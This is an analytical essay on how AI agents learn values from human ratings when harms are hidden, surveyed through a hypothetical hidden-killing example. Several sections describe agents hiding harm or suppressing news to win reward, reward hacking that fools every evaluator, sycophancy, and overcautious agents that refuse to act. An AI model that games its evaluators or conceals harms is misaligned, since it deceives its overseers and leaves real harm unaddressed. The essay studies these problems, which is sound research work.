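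Some experimental evidence suggests that human-like concepts help. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* describes agents that repeatedly choose between actions and receive rewards based on people's judgements of those actions. The researchers covered ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They report that agents which represent the world more as people do can learn such values more safely. But people judged the actions from written descriptions, so a harm that the text did not reveal or suggest could not affect the reward.

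Exam-style tests of a model's moral knowledge could also be misleading. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that tests designed for people work because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. Someone who correctly answers a well-chosen set of questions about a concept usually understands it. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, it may give the same answers without understanding it. For instance, a model might answer every exam question about murder correctly and still ignore unrecorded deaths when it chooses a plan.

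This evidence bears only indirectly on hidden harms. For a direct test, researchers could fit a reward model to comparisons in which every visible killing had appeared on the news. They could then use it to train an agent that could either stop an unreported killing or, at a slightly smaller penalty, make sure nobody found out. The agent's choice would show what it had learned. Asking it whether unreported killings are bad would not be enough, because an agent that cared only about approval would also say yes.

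### Principles, related values and the state of the world

Developers can write down what they want as well as collect judgements of outcomes. The instruction "Prevent killings, including those that nobody will ever discover" explicitly covers a case that no comparison of outcomes can. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix argues that communication through language is necessary for robust value alignment. Unlike a program that only fits scores, a model that already uses words as people do has reason to interpret the instruction as being about killings.

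Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles in two stages. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. Then an AI uses the principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful, and the developers fit the reward model to these judgements instead of human comparisons. Companies also publish longer documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

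The principles change the standard by which the AI judges answers, but not necessarily the evidence it receives. An AI judge that has only an agent's report, like a critic that has only the rater's pictures, can't detect a killing that the report leaves out. Principles also compete with other sources of reward. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o, but the new reward based on users' ratings encouraged it.

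A person's known values are a further source of evidence about their unknown ones. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about far more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He calls this the value generalization problem and argues that it can be solved because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. An AI could therefore infer a person's values partly from their other values, using Bayesian models of how people think.

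According to de Font-Reaulx, the habit of representing values by simple utility functions has obscured this possibility. In a table that gives each outcome its own number, a value of −90 for reported killing implies nothing about the value of hidden killing. But suppose the AI also learns that the rater donates to famine relief in countries they will never visit, wants a missing friend to be alive, and would be angry if someone lied to them about a death. A concern for people's lives explains all of this as well as the rater's low scores for mass graves, while a dislike of upsetting news explains only the scores. This is a reason to set E close to zero in the equation relating D and E.

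This seems to be how we reach the same conclusion about one another, and it may be the best available argument that an AI could reach it too. The inference works less well when values do not fit together neatly, because a learner that expects a rational structure may overlook a real conflict between them or treat a sincere but unusual concern as a mistake. It also assumes that the AI has learned its starting values correctly. If the AI learned some of them from ratings of misleading evidence, the errors could spread to the values it infers from them.

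The state of the world is also evidence of what people want, because they have been changing it to suit themselves. Shah and colleagues developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), using the example of a robot that enters a room and finds an intact vase in the middle of the shortest path across it. Someone who did not care about the vase would probably have knocked it over by now, so its condition suggests that the person walks around it, even though the robot has never seen them do so. The method compares how people with different preferences would have acted, and favours the preferences most likely to have led to the present state.

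Suppose people who care about the vase leave it intact 95% of the time, and people who don't care leave it intact 10% of the time. If the robot initially thinks the two kinds of people are equally likely, seeing an intact vase raises its probability that the person cares to about 90%. The robot can learn this without asking for any comparisons and before it has broken anything.

When a harm is hidden, this reasoning can lead to the opposite of the truth. Suppose that people who object to a killing end it 95% of the time, and people who don't object end it 10% of the time. A robot that finds a killing still going on would infer only about a 5% chance that the people around it object. That would be reasonable if they knew about the killing. If they didn't, neither group would have intervened, and the fact that it continued is no evidence about their values. The robot again needs an account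 of what people believed.

Some human behaviour suggests that people care about harms they cannot see. People pay for autopsies, audits, food inspections and investigations of old mass graves, all of which tend to produce bad news. Someone who only wanted to avoid bad news would often do better not to look. This evidence is not conclusive, because inspections can also prevent later harms that people would see, so someone who cared only about appearances might still support them. Investigations of massacres whose perpetrators died long ago are harder to explain this way.

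## Acting while the values remain uncertain

An agent can act without settling on one set of values by looking for an action that is acceptable under every set that fits the person's judgements. Lang and colleagues call for research on learning methods that act conservatively in this way, because choosing one fitting set arbitrarily can be dangerous. In one of their examples, some of the fitting sets lead to worse behaviour than taking the judgements at face value.

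In the three-world example without the satellite image, a program given the rater's beliefs can determine that reported killing has a value of −90. For the values of peace, P, and hidden killing, H, it has only the equation 0.95 × P + 0.05 × H = 5. Suppose that every world's value must lie between −100 and 100. H can then be anything in that range, and P falls from about 10.5 when H is −100 to 0 when H is 100.

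| Situation | Action | Lowest possible change in value | Highest possible change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported killing | Suppress the news | −10 | 190 |
| Reported killing | Stop the killing | 90 | 100.5 |
| Peace | Start a hidden killing | −110.5 | 100 |
| Hidden killing | Stop the killing | −100 | 110.5 |
| Hidden killing | Expose the killing | −190 | 10 |

A worst-case chooser picks the action whose lowest possible change is highest, counting inaction as 0. If a killing is reported, it stops the killing, because stopping it guarantees a gain of at least 70, while suppressing the news could mean a loss of 11. These figures use the earlier penalties of 20 for stopping the killing and 1 for suppressing the news. The chooser would also never start a killing in a peaceful world, whereas the earlier agent might start one to avoid losing 1.

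If the killing is already hidden, however, the chooser neither ends it nor exposes it. The comparisons don't rule out that a hidden killing is the best possible outcome, so ending it could mean a loss of 100. Caution removes the motive to hide harm but doesn't give the chooser a reason to end it. Even a rough idea of the missing value would change this. If the chooser knew that a hidden killing was worth at most −14, it would accept a penalty of 20 to end one.

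The result also depends on the limits of −100 and 100, which do not come from the comparisons. With limits of −1,500 and 1,500, P could be as low as −74, and the chooser would no longer accept a penalty of 20 even to stop a reported killing.

Averaging over the fitting values can instead lead the agent to suppress the news. If H is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 100, its average is 0 and the average of P is about 5.3. After penalties, suppressing the news then gains 89 on average, while stopping the killing gains about 75. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that an agent which maximises its average reward over uncertain values behaves as if the average values were certain. The paper therefore uses a worst-case rule too.

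### A reward as evidence of what its designer wanted

An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on the terrain she has in mind, but it doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight through the lava.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

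P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the resulting behaviour)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the written one. On training maps without lava, every possible value for lava leads to the same behaviour, so the written reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

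It then samples several possible rewards and looks for the route whose lowest possible total is highest. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes six steps, two of them over lava, and a detour takes ten. If each step on lava could add anything between −10 and 10, the short route is worth between −6 and 34 and the detour is worth 10. The robot takes the detour because 10 is higher than −6, although the short route would be worth 14 if lava made no difference.

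Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. When the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it received only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain. The robot still did about as well. When the designer instead based the reward on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse because the classifier could easily mistake lava for the target.

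The method also helped when two sensors' readings matched in training but conflicted for lava, which looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on the other. The robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. If both sensors missed a hidden killing, their readings would not conflict, so the robot would have no such warning.

Lava is new to the robot, whereas raters may have already scored many calm pictures that hide killings. An agent can remain uncertain about the value of these pictures only if it knows what the raters could not see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern, and they leave systematic errors to later work. Raters make a systematic error when they score every hidden killing as if it were probably peace.

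### Asking which side effects matter

A cautious agent can also ask for permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. The robot divides the features of the building into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It treats the uncertain features as forbidden until someone gives it permission to change them.

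Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It finds the best route as if it were allowed to change every feature it is unsure about, and notes which ones that route would change. It then forbids those changes in various combinations and plans again, until no new features appear. The robot doesn't need to ask about a box that none of these routes would disturb.

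If the robot can ask only one question, about a few features at once, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most the robot could have gained by asking about other features instead, over all the answers the user might give. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their method always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them.

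This version assumes that the robot already has a safe route and is looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop that assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot keeps asking questions until it finds a safe way to reach its goal or can prove that there is none.

Suppose that two routes cross the same carpet, and one also requires opening a door while the other requires moving a box. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the user will allow it to dirty the carpet, and a 60% chance for each of the other changes. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Asking first about the changes that the user is more likely to allow takes 2.24. Zhang and colleagues' method looks for questions that make the most progress towards either finding a permitted route or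 showing that there is none. In simulations it needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, with far less computation.

These questions have an advantage over comparisons of pictures when harms are hidden. If a user forbids the robot to dirty the carpet, the rule applies to the carpet itself, so a robot that stained it and covered the stain with a rug would still break the rule, even if a photograph showed no stain. Similarly, an agent could ask whether it may cause deaths that nobody will report, without needing a picture of such a death.

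But the robot can only ask about features in its model. Zhang and colleagues assume that it starts with a complete model of how its actions affect the world, and that the user understands every feature in it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, considers robots with incomplete models, such as one that pushes a box across a rug without representing the dirt it leaves behind. Such a robot can't ask permission to dirty the rug. Inverse reward design has a similar weakness, because it scores outcomes by adding up weighted features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably none of the rewards it could consider would match the true one.

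Zhang and colleagues also assume that features stay as they are unless the agent changes them. A hidden killing continues without the agent's help, and a rule against making harmful changes gives the agent no reason to interfere.

### Too cautious to help

The most obvious drawback of caution is that the agent may do very little. A robot that stays still changes nothing and satisfies every restriction, so Zhang and colleagues also require theirs to reach its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

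The same thing can happen with a reported killing. Stopping it guaranteed a gain of 70 after the penalty. Suppose the peace mission would also have one other effect, which raters have never been able to see and which could be worth anything between −100 and 100. The worst case is now a loss of 30, so the agent lets the killing continue. Almost any large action in the real world has at least one such effect, so an agent that insisted on a guarantee would need to ask many questions or start with a good idea of which effects matter.

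### What counts as doing nothing

The worst-case chooser left the hidden killing alone because it compared every action with leaving things as they were. Other comparisons lead to a different choice. The table applies three of them to an already hidden killing that the agent can end at a penalty of 20.

| Point of comparison | Worst case if it leaves the killing alone | Worst case if it ends the killing | Choice |
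|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden killing | 0 | −120 | Leave it alone |
| Peace | −110.5 | −20 | End it |
| A reported killing | −10 | 70 | End it |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why this happens. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change what an agent with a single set of values chooses. But an agent that plans for the worst case has many sets, and must decide which outcome to give the same value in all of them. That outcome then carries no uncertainty, so it looks safe. If it is one of two available options, the agent will choose it unless the other option is better under every set of values.

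The researchers tried three points of comparison: the robot's starting position, its average experience in training and the other routes available. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The training average worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

An agent that compared everything with peace would be as willing to close down a secret charity as to stop a killing, if all it knew was that calm pictures sometimes concealed such a charity. Even if peace seems the natural standard for judging a killing, using it for killings but not for charities requires a judgement about which is bad, and the agent did not get that judgement from the comparisons.

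Even "doing nothing" can be ambiguous. Suppose a killing is in the news today, but the reporters will leave next week and it will continue unseen. An agent that compares outcomes with today's situation will stop the killing, because ending it is at least 70 better than a reported killing. An agent that compares outcomes with what would happen without its help will let the killing continue, because ending it could be 120 worse than a hidden killing.

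### Pessimistic reward models

Researchers have applied similar caution to the reward models used to train language models. They usually fit several models to the same kind of data and lower an answer's score when the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways of doing this are special cases or approximations of one formula:

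cautious score = −c × ln(average of exp(−r / c))

where r is each model's score and c sets the degree of caution. Suppose that eight of ten models score an outcome at 5 and two score it at −90. When c is very large, the result is close to the plain average of −14. It falls to about −22 with c at 100 and −74 with c at 10, and approaches the lowest score, −90, as c shrinks to zero. The two dissenting models could therefore stop an agent from pursuing a bad outcome that the other eight had missed.

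Hahami and colleagues note that a pessimistic score is only as informative as the range of rewards that goes into it. If all ten models score a hidden killing at 5, the formula gives 5 however cautious we make it. This is likely when every model learns from raters who saw calm pictures.

Experiments show the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of five reward models that differed in their random starting points. A larger reward model rated the summaries selected by one of these groups above the original model's 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for those selected by a single reward model. But the models in a group also shared mistakes. When the researchers trained an assistant on a group's average score, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with only about 8% of the answers that people preferred.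 All five models gave lists high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on school mathematics problems. Training was smoother with several evaluators than with one, but the share of correct answers eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The model seems to have found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

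Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that we cannot detect a mistake shared by every evaluator from the scores alone. If we raise the assumed true quality of an answer and lower the shared error by the same amount, the scores stay the same. In the killing example, a score of 5 for a hidden killing could be a true value of −90 plus an error of 95, or a true value of 5 with no error. We cannot detect the mistake from the average over all calm pictures either, since 5 is the right average.

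Adding evaluators helps less when their errors are correlated. If ρ is the average correlation and every evaluator is equally accurate, J evaluators are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number are worth only two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators were worth about one and a half. In another, the average score of five evaluators picked correct answers to mathematics problems about 3 percentage points more often than single evaluators did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including taking the lowest, clearly improved on the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this was a narrow test.

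Other methods penalise unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the program generates several answers, lowers each one's score according to how much it differs from normal answers, and picks the highest. This could help with something unfamiliar, like lava. But calm pictures are familiar, and a reward model that receives only the pictures has no information that would justify penalising them. One that also receives records of the killing might penalise them at first, but the penalty would probably shrink as raters approved more hidden killings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the reward model's uncertainty with uncertainty about people's preferences. Both may be low if everyone has confidently missed the same harm.

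A group of models could still reproduce the worst-case calculation if its members disagreed about the values that the ratings do not determine. One member would value hidden killing at −100 and another at 100, and each would value peace at whatever level kept the score of calm pictures at 5. Training the models from different random starting points is unlikely to produce such a group, because standard training assigns every calm picture's score directly to the world behind it. The developers would have to model what the raters could not see and spread the members across the values that fit the ratings.

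Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting an error shared by a group of evaluators requires either further assumptions or a measure of quality from outside the group. A single imperfect measure is not enough, since its own random errors cannot be told apart from errors the evaluators share. Two measures with unrelated errors can separate the two kinds of error, but this may take a lot of data. In their test on real mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were too few for a useful guarantee, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be necessary. Hidden killings, unlike mathematics problems, have no answer key, so the outside measures would have to be something like two independent teams of inspectors, each able to find killings that the raters cannot see.
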